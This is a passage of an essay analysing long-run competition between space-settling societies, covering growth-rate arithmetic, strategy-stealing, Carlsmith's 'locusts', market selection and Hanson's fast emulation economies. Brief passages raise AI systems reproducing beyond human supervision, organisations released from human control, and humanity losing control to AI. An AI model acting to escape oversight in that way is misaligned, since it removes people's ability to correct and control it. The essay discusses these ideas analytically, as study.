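The festival enclave's share of the combined wealth is about 27 per cent after 100 years and 0.8 per cent after 500. Over those 500 years, its wealth grows about 20,000-fold. Bostrom would say that it is being outcompeted in the milder of his two senses, because its share has shrunk even though it has survived and, in this case, prospered.

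The festival enclave may not have lost anything. It would be just as wealthy if its neighbour had never existed, and its members can hold festivals 20,000 times as lavish as their ancestors' were. If they care only about how they live, they have no reason to mind that their neighbour is richer.

The festival enclave's members do have a reason to mind if relative wealth turns into control. After 500 years the neighbour is about 131 times as rich, so it could spend 1 per cent of its wealth on weapons, and that would be more than everything the festival enclave owns. The festival enclave then keeps its territory only because its neighbour is peaceful or because attacking is very inefficient, as it would be under defence dominance.

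The two enclaves may also want the same things. The richer one can always bid more in an auction for an empty star, and the number of stars is limited. An enclave that started with one star and expanded its territory by 3 per cent a year would need about 1,800 years to exceed the highest estimate of the number of stars within reach, although the speed of light would slow it down long before then. Over 1,800 years, a lead of one percentage point in annual growth makes the faster enclave about 40 million times as rich as the slower one. The competition could therefore end fairly soon by cosmic standards and still have lasted long enough to matter.

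The effect on the world also depends on what the neighbour does with its 99 per cent. If its people also live well, in a way that the festival enclave would never choose, the falling share is a loss for festivals but perhaps not for the world. If the neighbour is an economy of mindless outsourcers, almost all the wealth in existence benefits nobody. We cannot tell from the growth rates alone which case we are in.

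### Giving up values in advance

The members of the festival enclave can also work out that their share will fall to a tenth in about 225 years, and they may decide that being that weak is too dangerous. If so, they will abolish the festivals now, while they are still as strong as their neighbour.

In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that pressure from a group with an advantage will eventually reach all the others, which must either copy it or lose their resources to it. Groups that look ahead will copy it early, so values can erode without anybody being overrun. An observer who checked only whether the enclave still existed and how much it owned would find nothing wrong, because the enclave would have lost only its fidelity to its original values.

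Festivals can disappear even if both enclaves love them. Both enclaves grow at 2 per cent if they both keep their festivals and at 3 per cent if they both abolish them, and in either case each holds half of the total wealth forever. Suppose that both would rather have the festivals than the extra wealth. Each may still abolish them for fear of being the only one to keep them. A binding agreement would solve the problem, so the argument needs the premise that no agreement stops the race.

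Fear of this kind can also be mistaken. An enclave that overestimates how fast its rivals are growing, or how easily they could attack, will give up its way of life unnecessarily. Its rivals will then see it growing faster and may give up theirs too.

But the anticipatory effect has a limit. Members who would rather hold 0.8 per cent of the wealth with festivals than half of it without them have no reason to abolish them, as long as they can be sure of keeping the 0.8 per cent. Only an enclave that wants a large share for its own sake, or that fears for its survival, has a reason to give up its values in advance, and secure borders would remove the second reason.

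### Farming as a precedent

Assadi uses the term evolutionary future for a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that the leading powers might have reached by bargaining counts as chosen, even if it fully satisfies none of them. Competition set up on purpose, such as a market that a government created to keep prices down, doesn't make a future evolutionary either. The definition doesn't require an evolutionary future to be bad.

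The main precedent is the spread of farming. Farmers' larger numbers let them displace or absorb most foragers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in the history of the human race. Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across continents, so even a band that saw what was happening could not have stopped it.

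Farming is good evidence that a practice can spread almost everywhere while making the people who adopt it worse off, even when they are able to think ahead. It is weaker evidence for a lasting disaster. Assadi says the competitive account of how farming spread is a plausible reading of the genetic evidence but not the only possible one. Farming also led, after many miserable generations, to societies in which most people alive today would rather live, though it may have shaped the values behind that preference.

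Many people object that, over the long run, technology and competition between states seem to have made life better and freer. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after earlier revolutions such as the adoption of farming. The improvement after the Industrial Revolution may have had a special cause. Machines made human labour more productive, and a nation's power came to depend on educated and free citizens who supported it. For about two hundred years, a state that wanted to be strong had a reason to treat its people well. If machines replace human labour instead of making it more productive, that reason may disappear.

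Assadi considers, as further evidence for optimism, that modern countries survive despite many practices that put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might make them more competitive. But their ability to do so may depend on two temporary conditions. First, incomes are far above subsistence and still rising, which cannot continue indefinitely if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. Second, technology changes too fast for any set of institutions to stay advantageous long enough to drive out the rest.

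An old and fully settled enclave universe might meet neither condition. If its inhabitants had discovered every useful technology and claimed every star, population growth could push incomes back towards subsistence, and selection would have millions of years to work on institutions in an unchanging environment. In one of Assadi's scenarios, settlers who use the resources of space only to make more settlers gradually displace those who also use them for other goals, and those other goals disappear. I find the argument about time more convincing than the one about income, because an enclave that controls its own births can keep its members rich for as long as it keeps its territory.

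### Three conditions and a lower bound

Three conditions could each prevent an evolutionary future, according to Assadi. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination could let independent powers do the same by agreement, and how they might manage this is a large subject in itself. Or a strong defensive advantage could let each local authority ignore its competitors. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if none of these conditions held. That gives a lower bound on its probability:

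P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi puts no numbers into this formula, so the following are illustrative. If the three terms have probabilities of 50, 60 and 50 per cent, the lower bound is 15 per cent. These probabilities are conditional on humanity not going extinct or losing control to AI systems first. If there is a 20 per cent chance that one of these happens, the bound falls to 12 per cent.

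The result is only a lower bound because even if a world government formed, it might fail to restrain competition or might not last. One that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have lasted for a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. The researcher Lukas Finnveden also pointed out to Assadi that the problem would arise again every time civilisations from different planets met.

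Assadi aims to show that dismissing an evolutionary future requires very confident beliefs. The formula supports this, though the beliefs may not feel extreme to the person who holds them. Someone who gives each of the three conditions an 80 per cent chance of holding if the ones before it fail gets a bound of 0.8 per cent. None of these judgements seems reckless, but together they imply more than 99 per cent confidence that at least one condition will hold.

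The bound also assumes that competition is certain to produce an unwanted future when all three conditions are absent. But the conditions bear on only two of the argument's four premises. World government and multilateral coordination would falsify the premise that no agreement stops the race, and a defensive advantage would falsify the premise that growth brings control. The formula omits the possibility that valued activities don't reduce growth, or that the race ends too soon to matter. In either case, people could get a future they wanted even if all three conditions were absent.

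We can fix this by adding a fourth term for the chance that unrestrained competition would produce a future almost nobody wanted. If that chance is one half, the illustrative 15 per cent becomes 7.5 per cent, before any adjustment for extinction. This is still far too high to ignore, but much of the disagreement is about the fourth term, and history is of very little help in estimating it.

Even if an evolutionary future were very likely, it would still be unclear what to do about it. Assadi notes that the more you believe competition shapes history, the less you should expect anyone's good decisions to stop it.

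### Whether foresight would weaken selection

The comparison with biological evolution may be misleading because enclaves, unlike RNA, can plan. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop a similar objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Much of what they say also applies to enclaves.

Natural selection in the minimal sense requires only that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. Enclaves could meet all three conditions. However, Boudry and Friederich follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Empires and human societies are a marginal case because they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. Evolution is also less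 Darwinian when individuals copy traits from unrelated neighbours, as companies copy each other's products and enclaves might copy each other's laws. Most importantly, it is less Darwinian when intelligent agents decide what to select for.

Domestic animals show how much this last difference matters. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and an aggressive dog is likely to die without offspring. This meets the minimal definition of selection, yet it favours the opposite of selfishness. Markets can work similarly. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

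Within an enclave, the members or founders can select for whatever traits they like, as breeders do. Between enclaves, nobody plays this role unless a common authority takes it on. An enclave can foresee that its festivals will reduce its growth by a percentage point, but it cannot decide that slower growth will have no consequences. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can produce results that none of the competitors intended. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. By that test, enclaves with no authority above them are feral from the start, because they control their own reproduction.

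Foresight can even speed up erosion. A blind replicator changes only when a chance mutation helps, and the new type then takes many generations to spread. An enclave that can see what works can copy it at once, as the anticipatory effect shows. Copying from neighbours makes the lines of descent less clear, as Godfrey-Smith's framework implies, but it could also spread a growth-maximising charter through a thousand enclaves much faster than conquest would.

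Even so, the objection is right that enclaves differ from the RNA in the dish in two ways. Enclaves that foresee a race nobody wants can try to negotiate an end to it. They can also choose their trading partners. If enough rich enclaves refused to trade with neighbours that had abolished leisure or engineered away consciousness, decency would be profitable, as safety is for an airline. This would work only while trade made a large difference to growth and buyers could see how their partners lived. An enclave that produced everything it needed could ignore the boycott.

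Boudry and Friederich also ask why minds far more intelligent than ours would submit to blind selection. The answer depends on how many such minds there are. A single one could plan its own development as it liked, but a thousand, each unable to control the others, could all see where their competition was heading and still fail to agree on how to stop it. Greater intelligence would presumably improve their chances of agreeing.

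Bostrom's position is compatible with most of this. He does not predict either of his scenarios, and he allows that unguided evolution might turn out well, but he argues that we have no good reason to assume it will. To defend that claim, he only has to show that foresighted enclaves might fail to restrain one another, which is much easier than showing that they would fail.

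## Whether living by one's values must slow an enclave's growth

The festival enclave fell behind because it spent a third of its income on festivals from the first year. It could have reinvested all its income, grown at 3 per cent a year like its neighbour, and started its festivals 500 years later. By then it would have been about 130 times as rich as if it had held festivals from the start. If it then spent 1 per cent of its wealth on festivals each year, it would spend more in the first year than it would have spent in all 500 years by starting at once.

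An enclave that cares deeply about festivals can still grow as fast as a rival that cares only about growth, provided its members are willing to postpone the festivals and still want them later. This possibility undermines the premise that valued activities slow growth.

### Compete first, spend later

In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argues that natural selection does not favour selfishness in itself. Anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want the resources for. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. A sensible altruist would expand as fast as the egoist, or work with others to stop him, and use her share to make people happy later, because starting sooner would let him expand unchecked. As long as the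 two behave identically, selection cannot favour one over the other.

History seems to show that living by one's values does slow growth, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is poor planning. Animals follow drives and rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so the ones that spread are those whose drives happen to make them spread. Similarly, human organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand readily, while others struggle to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values. The second is that values are not passed on accurately. Parents can't choose what their children will value, and a charitable foundation slowly takes on the values of the people it can hire. Digital minds that planned well and copied themselves accurately would have neither problem.

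Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a similar argument about space. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to settle an empty universe at the same time. One wants to create many people with rich, happy lives, and the other only wants to expand as fast as possible. The first can also send out self-copying probes at close to top speed, and start creating happy people only after the probes have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

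This plan only requires probes to carry an extra instruction. A probe that builds more probes needs an AI, star maps and an enormous technical library, and a directive about what to do after the race might add a billionth to that data. It could be as short as an order to obey later messages. The data is itself a tiny part of a craft that also carries engines, fuel, shielding and a factory. Shulman guessed that the directive might slow travel by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the happy civilisation would then fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, far less than a meteorite strike could set it back.

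In an endless universe even that would eventually end the slower enclave's growth, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take everything beyond. The expansion of space prevents this by limiting how far anyone can go. It also limits how much fuel is worth burning. Early in the race, burning a whole star to speed up the next launch may bring many new systems within reach, but no enclave that wants to use stars for something else has reason to burn the last ones it can reach.

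The trillionth is an illustration, and nobody has measured anything like it. It also covers only the resources needed to carry the instruction. Keeping a civilisation loyal to it for billions of years could take far more. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano argued that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory first. A reader replied that the agents with stable values we could build in time might be too inefficient to survive among rivals with other designs. Some of those rivals might also plan just as well and save resources by not caring what their descendants value.

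### What a small diversion costs

Many enclaves would rather spend a little now than nothing. To see what this costs, suppose that the fastest party multiplies its resources by a factor W before they run out, and that growth is exponential. An enclave that gives up a fraction s of that growth rate multiplies its resources by only W to the power 1 − s. Its size relative to the fastest party is therefore

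relative size = W^(1 − s) / W = W^(−s).

If W is 10³⁰, the fastest party doubles about 100 times. An enclave with s of 1 per cent doubles 99 times and ends up half as large as the fastest party. With s of 10 per cent, it doubles only 90 times and ends up about a thousandth as large.

| Growth of the fastest party (W) | s = 0.1% | s = 1% | s = 10% | s = one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
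| 10¹⁰ | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The festival enclave is in the last column. By contrast, an enclave that gave up a trillionth of its growth rate would lose less than one part in ten billion, even if W were 10³⁰.

A factor of 10³⁰ is a severe test. Ord estimates that at most about 10²³ stars are within reach, so an enclave could grow that much only if it started with at most about a ten-millionth of one star's resources. An enclave that already owned a star system would face a W of at most about 10²³, so giving up 1 per cent of its growth rate would leave it with at least 59 per cent of the fastest party's size.

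What matters is the share of the growth rate that an enclave gives up, which can be very different from the share of its income. If savings determine how fast an enclave grows, spending a tenth of its income costs it about a tenth of its growth. But once the speed of its ships sets the pace, an enclave could spend nearly everything it earns in its older systems on festivals and expand no more slowly. (Growth is then no longer exponential, and flying 1 per cent slower means reaching about 3 per cent less space, unless faster rivals block the way.)

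Values that take few resources to uphold can also slow an enclave's growth. Suppose an enclave requires settlers to get permission from home before they build their next ship. The rule takes little effort to administer, but waiting for a reply could easily double the time between one settlement and the next. An enclave that wants to keep up with others should therefore look for values it can satisfy away from the frontier, and settle its disagreements before its ships leave.

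### Why competition might favour patience

Christiano also claims that selection favours people who care about the distant future. Patient investors save more and end up owning more. People who care about later generations may have more children, and people who care about government a century from now will use their influence to shape it rather than to win today's vote. If this continued for a thousand years, the most influential people would be those who had cared all along about what happened that far ahead. Preferences about one's own near future would slowly die out.

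There is a precise version of this in economics. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study markets in which people can insure against every possible event. They prove that when no one can gain without someone else losing, only two things decide who survives. One is the discount factor, the weight someone gives to next year's consumption compared with this year's. The other is how accurate their beliefs are. In a survey of such results, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two into a survival index for the simplest case:

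survival index = log β − I.

Here β is the discount factor, and I measures how far a trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities, so it is zero when those beliefs are exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards zero.

Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. An enclave with a discount factor of 0.99 that believes a fair coin will land heads 60 per cent of the time has an index of about −0.030. A rival with perfectly accurate beliefs but a discount factor of 0.96 has a lower index, about −0.041, so the rival vanishes.

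The formula does not include what the traders want to buy, so a monastery and a tyranny that are equally patient do equally well. This supports Christiano's claim that selection need not disfavor good values, but it also means that patience gives good values no advantage over bad ones.

The result depends on conditions that enclaves might not meet. The proof assumes that the total amount of goods stays within fixed bounds. In a growing economy, survival also depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption. If people can't insure against everything, the result can fail completely. Overconfident traders may then bid up the price of investments until accurate traders save less and eventually disappear. Star systems that wait years for each other's messages would find many kinds of insurance hard to arrange. The model also leaves out theft and conquest, so it describes enclaves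 whose property is already secure.

In *Long Views Are Coming*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that competition will eventually produce groups, such as firms, religions or nations, that care about the distant future and can plan for it. He expects these groups to dominate. He welcomes this because people now neglect the long run and tolerate avoidable risks of extinction. Each group also has its own reasons to learn to plan ahead, so nobody needs to coordinate the change.

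However, one of Hanson's suggestions shows how an enclave could lose its values in the process of becoming patient. If no setting makes ordinary humans take a long view, he would consider releasing organisations from tight human control and letting selection favour those that plan best. He is hesitant about creating powerful entities that disagree with the people alive at the time, but he fears that the future will otherwise be neglected forever. An enclave run by such an organisation might keep its share of the universe indefinitely without giving its members what they wanted from it.

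Patience has also been slow to spread. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* points out that returns on investment have long been well above economic growth. A group that took a long view could use those returns to buy future influence cheaply, yet hardly any do. One possible reason is that a child carries half of each parent's genes, so we may have evolved to value the next generation about half as much as ourselves. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is a discount rate of a little under 3 per cent a year. Another is that people are so bad at long-term planning, and so inclined to steal from large funds, that groups have learned not to trust them with long-term plans or large funds. Hanson, the paper's author, leans towards a third explanation, that cultures do learn to plan ahead, but slowly and in only a few areas. Religions, for example, put great effort into teaching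 the young and making converts.

Digital minds that didn't age could remove some of these obstacles, but the record so far is a reason to doubt that patience will spread quickly. An enclave that expects to overtake its neighbours by being patient might run out of unclaimed stars long before the advantage shows.

### Values that can wait

A patient enclave has to postpone what it cares about, and it loses much less by postponing some values than others. A community that wants to discover as much mathematics as possible, or to create as many happy lives as it can, loses little by waiting a million years if it will then have far more resources, because it cares about the total and not about when each theorem or life is added.

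A community that wants to care for its sick can't put this off until it has finished growing, because the people who are ill today will be dead by then. A religion can't postpone its Sabbaths either. If its members do all the work and rest one day in seven, and growth depends on how much they work, then s is about 14 per cent. While the fastest party grows 10¹⁰-fold, they would end up about 27 times smaller than if they had never rested. They could avoid most of this loss by having machines work through the Sabbath, but only if their religion allowed it.

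Some values rule out the methods by which enclaves grow. Tomasik contrasts the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade procreation, with Catholics, whose Church prohibits birth control. However long they waited, the Shakers could become as numerous as the Catholics only by winning converts. An enclave that refused to copy minds, or to settle planets with life on them, would have a similar handicap.

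Hanson explains in *Long Views Are Competitive* why a longer horizon leaves less room for anything except staying competitive. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and even meals to spend the day on art, but someone who cares about the next ten years has to eat, earn a living and keep their friends. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last the year, but it is much less likely to last for decades. The table shows the same pattern for enclaves: the longer they compete, the larger W becomes and the less an enclave can give up while remaining competitive.

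Spending later therefore protects what an enclave will eventually do with its resources but sacrifices how its members live until then. An enclave that postpones its festivals for five hundred years, for example, deprives about twenty human generations of them. If the point of an enclave is to let people live in a particular way, how they live in the meantime is most of what they wanted to protect.

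### Whether altruists would gain ground

Tomasik accepts that compassion for the weak may never disappear, because some compassionate agents will compete as hard as anyone. But he expects it to remain a minority value. Much of today's kindness comes from emotions that are a by-product of evolution, and selection could remove them. Companies and states can also plan strategically, and most of them aren't trying to help the powerless.

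Tomasik doubts that planning extremely far ahead brings much extra power. An investor who thinks a century ahead will do better than one who thinks a year ahead, but it's hard to name anything that a person concerned with the next million years could do to displace a rich company that plans well for the next ten. Gaining early influence over advanced AI might be an example, but rich egoists and the US military are interested in that too. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years also has strong reason to be patient. His best guess is that the future mix of selfish and altruistic forces will look something like the mix among powerful people today.

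These are good objections to the idea that altruists will increase their share, but much weaker objections to the idea that they can keep the share they have, which is enough for an enclave that doesn't want a larger one. Tomasik's immortal egoist and Christiano's patient altruist would both save everything, so neither would outgrow the other.

Christiano's argument doesn't require altruists to be a majority either. He thinks they might produce most of the value in the world, by his own standards, with 1 per cent of its resources, because selfish people have no particular reason to create large, happy populations. He also guesses that a future built on a bargain among everyone's long-term preferences would be perhaps 10 times worse than one built on his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. These numbers are intuitions, and they depend on people's long-term preferences being as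 kind as they say. Christiano concedes that values could change a great deal during the transition to machine intelligence, before anyone has built agents that can preserve them. He puts the chance that humanity handles this well between 50 and 90 per cent.

### Carlsmith's locusts

In the talk quoted earlier, Carlsmith asks whether good values have a built-in disadvantage that planning cannot remove. He first sets aside competition that everyone would like to end. If two enclaves each build a huge arsenal only because the other does, both would gain from an agreement to stop, and better technology may help them make one. He is more worried about failures of the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals. That ability would let them compete first and later use their gains for what they value.

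His main counterexample is a civilisation of "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up a galaxy got them to the next one 1 per cent faster, they would refuse to sign a treaty against it, because they like burning galaxies. A civilisation that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would gladly sign, and so would an enclave that wanted to fill them with happy people, because both would need the galaxies. The locusts also enjoy building weapons, so nobody can persuade them to give up an arms race.

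An enclave can copy the locusts' strategy, but doing so destroys the resources it is competing for. By the formula, if W is 10³⁰ and burning resources adds 1 per cent to the growth rate, an enclave that burns nothing ends up with roughly half the territory it could have had. Matching the locusts is therefore worthwhile only if it uses up less than half of what the enclave captures. If the locusts burn nearly everything, the enclave does better to fall behind, as long as they can't take what it has. That depends on how hard it is to seize a defended star system.

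Carlsmith lists several less exotic ways for strategy-stealing to fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent would count as a loss in itself. Good agents may have fragile humans to protect, while their rivals have nobody. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. Reckless agents may get ahead of careful ones because they don't stop to think, even if they would regret their choices on reflection. Carlsmith notes that the competitive success of liberal societies, which people sometimes cite in reply, is evidence from only about a hundred years and only the political systems that people happened to try.

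At least some of these disadvantages seem more likely to matter than locusts do, because they don't require a strange new creature. Any enclave that bans slavery, for example, already has a constraint that a neighbour might lack.

Most of the replies were about the locusts. A member of the audience suggested that many failures of strategy-stealing could hurt bad agents as easily as good ones. Carlsmith granted that a bad value system might have the same handicaps, and added that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he was free to pick whichever rival had an advantage over good values. It would be surprising if good values could match every conceivable opponent, and the one that beats them may never appear. He also pointed out that competitive strength has no single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

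Another questioner said that no full locusts exist today, so we should worry about partial ones. Carlsmith replied that competition could still gradually push agents toward becoming full ones. An agent that starts to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that values them only as means, and selection could repeat this step many times. Locusts could then evolve from ordinary enclaves without anyone deciding to create them.

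In a written reply to the talk, one reader put the chance of defence dominance in space at about 80 per cent. Leaving locusts entirely alone would then lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, assuming they get everything if attacking is easy and nothing if it is hard. But if attacking is hard, locusts could also keep any territory they reached first. If they claimed a tenth of the stars in that case, the expected loss would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 per cent. The reader accepted that precautions would be necessary until we know whether attacking is easy or hard.

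A locust universe might also be less empty than the name suggests. Its inhabitants would probably need to be very intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might also be as varied as the life in an ecosystem. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously, but thinks there is a real chance that such a world would be terrible, with war and a great deal of suffering. He concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned, although whoever enforced the limits might become a tyrant or stop all progress.

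### When to stop competing

An enclave that plans to compete first and spend later has to start spending at some point. If its wealth grows by 3 per cent a year, waiting one more year always allows a slightly better festival, so a perfectly patient enclave could postpone the festival forever. In principle, finite resources remove the reason to wait, because waiting gains nothing once there is nothing left to claim and no better technology to invest in. In practice, the enclave also has to be safe from its neighbours before it can stop competing, and it may never be sure that it is.

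By the end of the race, an enclave may no longer want to stop growing. Until then, its members will have been rewarding whoever was best at growing and choosing leaders who were good at refusing things that slow growth, such as festivals. Christiano observes that organisations expand more easily if they like expansion for its own sake, so an enclave has a reason to encourage that attitude. Self-copying probes could be less vulnerable than people to this drift, if their instructions stayed intact.

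The strategy also makes locusts harder to deal with. Until the race ends, a patient enclave looks very much like a locust, since it puts everything into growth rather than enjoying what it has. An authority that wanted to ban locusts would have to ask each enclave what it planned to do afterwards and decide whether to believe the answer, perhaps millions of years before anyone could check.

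## When faster computational civilisations would overtake slower enclaves

The festival enclave fell behind a neighbour whose growth rate was one percentage point higher. The difference in growth rates could be far larger between an enclave of biological humans and a computational civilisation, a society made up mainly of digital minds. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in 23 years, while a digital one might double in a month. At that rate, the digital society would catch up in ten months if the humans started a thousand times as rich, and in twenty months if they started a million times as rich.

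### Why a digital economy could double in weeks

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a world of "ems", emulations of particular human brains that run on computers, and expects its economy to double every few weeks. The main reason is that factories could make workers as fast as they make anything else. In a human economy, the number of machines can grow much faster than the number of people, so each extra machine has fewer people to operate it. A new em needs only a computer and a copy of a mind that already knows the job.

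Hanson estimates a doubling time of a few weeks in two ways. The first uses the time present-day factories would need to produce their own mass in goods, and the second extrapolates from history. In an interview on Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, he describes three ages of steady growth (foraging, farming and industry), separated by sudden jumps that each made the economy double 50 or more times faster. Farming economies doubled about every thousand years. If the jump to industry and the next one were each exactly 50-fold, the doubling time would fall to 20 years and then to five months, so getting below one month would take a much bigger next jump. I put more weight on the factory estimate, since two past jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third. But the slowest part of an economy can hold back the rest. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, notes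 that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task.

Fast thinking adds little to growth. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulated mind to rise in proportion to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A firm could run a thousand minds at human speed for the price of one running a thousand times faster, and get roughly as much work done.

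The same holds for energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts. An em that needed as much at human speed would need 20 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 20 megawatts at a million times. Each year of experience would still take about 175 kilowatt-hours, but the em would use that energy within hours at the first speed and within seconds at the second. The power all turns into heat, and Hanson imagines em cities in which cooling pipes take up about half the volume. He expects better hardware, though, to need far less energy than a brain.

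In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson uses this cost to argue that the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford a million researchers who each think a million times faster than a human. Such a team would cost at least as much as a trillion ems at human speed. He is responding to people who imagine the team finishing centuries of work in under a second.

Speed helps most where one mind has to keep track of many things or react before someone else does, so managers in Hanson's world run fast. But fast minds have to live close together to talk without delay. At a thousand times human speed, two people more than about 15 kilometres apart would notice a lag in conversation, because light would take a tenth of a subjective second for the round trip. Over the distance from the Earth to the Sun, each message would take nearly six subjective days to arrive.

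### Copies that work as one

Some groups of copies might get much more done than others with the same hardware. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members willingly accept deletion to further the group's aims.

People work far better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A superorganism could save a member at its best moment, start a copy from that moment for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson expects ordinary ems to use short-lived copies too, and estimates that these would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the group would lose whatever the copies had learned.

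The larger gains might come from training. A superorganism could teach a million copies of one mind by a million different methods, keep the best, delete the rest, and repeat. It could test copies for loyalty just as thoroughly. Since a copy's values might drift with experience, the superorganism would replace it with a fresh one before that happened.

Whether people would agree to be deleted depends partly on what they think counts as survival. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Only a few people need to be willing, because they can copy themselves.

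If anyone may make copies, competition would push wages down until they barely cover the rent of a computer. A lineage of copies with even a modest advantage could then bid that rent above what individuals who want to go on living can pay. A national ban on superorganisms might fail for the same reason as other domestic restraint, but faster, because with doubling times of weeks, a rival that allowed them could soon dominate the country economically and militarily.

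Superorganisms could also fight wars too deadly for individuals to accept. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy completely but provokes retaliation that kills 90 per cent of the attackers. Individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies. If it doubled every month, it would be back to its old size in a little over three months.

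The same techniques could support peace. Rival superorganisms could inspect each other's territory with joint teams of copies, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they took no secrets home. Human inspectors would remember what they saw, so a digital neighbour would have a reason to keep them out. A slow enclave might solve this problem if one trusted member agreed to become an emulation.

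### Dealing with people who live a thousand times faster

At a thousand times human speed, the delays of ordinary government become very long.

| Calendar time | What a slow society might do in it | Time for a mind running 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Pause in a conversation | 17 minutes |
| 1 hour | Gather ministers in an emergency | 6 weeks |
| 8 hours | Sleep on an offer | 11 months |
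| 1 month | Hold a round of talks | 83 years |
| 1 year | Ratify a treaty | 1,000 years |
| 4 years | Send a signal to a star four light years away | 4,000 years |

The fast society could avoid the tedium of talking to slow people by sending envoys who run at human speed. Ems can change speed by changing hardware, and running the envoys this slowly would cost a thousandth as much as usual. But during a month of talks, their society would live through 83 years, and their government might no longer want the deal.

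The fast side would also be much better prepared. Each night, while the human delegates slept, it could spend most of a subjective year studying their last offer and rehearsing replies. The human delegates could hire fast advisers, but would then depend on advice they had no time to check.

Long contracts are a bigger problem. If the borrowers were the faster society, a 30-year loan between the two would last 30,000 years for them, about six times as long as recorded history. A commenter on *Video Robin Hanson uploads economics 101* assumes that ems live 500 years in a month, compares a year-long investment to money lent at the dawn of civilisation, and asks how likely the lender would be to get it back.

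This is more worrying if an institution's risk of collapse depends on subjective time rather than calendar time. Suppose that a legal system has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing in each year that its members experience. A human-speed system would probably last for centuries, but one that ran a thousand times faster would have a 63 per cent chance of collapsing within a calendar year. Digital minds that live a very long time and keep perfect records might make their institutions more stable than ours, but the risk of collapse per subjective year would have to be about a thousand times lower for their institutions to be as reliable as ours over a calendar year.

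Hanson expects ems (emulated human minds) to become less adaptable with experience, so that after a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones. If they ran at a thousand times human speed, everyone who negotiated a treaty would have retired within months of calendar time. He also guesses, from the pattern of past eras, that the age of ems might last only a year or two before something else replaced it.

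However, slow humans could find some allies among retired ems. Running slowly costs less, so retired ems can make their savings last by slowing down. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest useful speed, a tenth of a billionth of human speed. Someone living at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Like a human enclave, these retirees would need their property to stay safe for long stretches of calendar time.

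In a crisis, the fast side has to decide how long to wait for the slow side to answer. Suppose a ship explodes near a shared border. While the slow government meets for an hour, the fast one spends six weeks wondering whether an attack is coming. The slow government could let machines respond for it, but then machines would be deciding whether it went to war.

Thinking faster doesn't make physical objects move faster, which helps a fast defender as much as a fast attacker. A missile that takes half an hour to arrive gives minds at this speed three subjective weeks to prepare.

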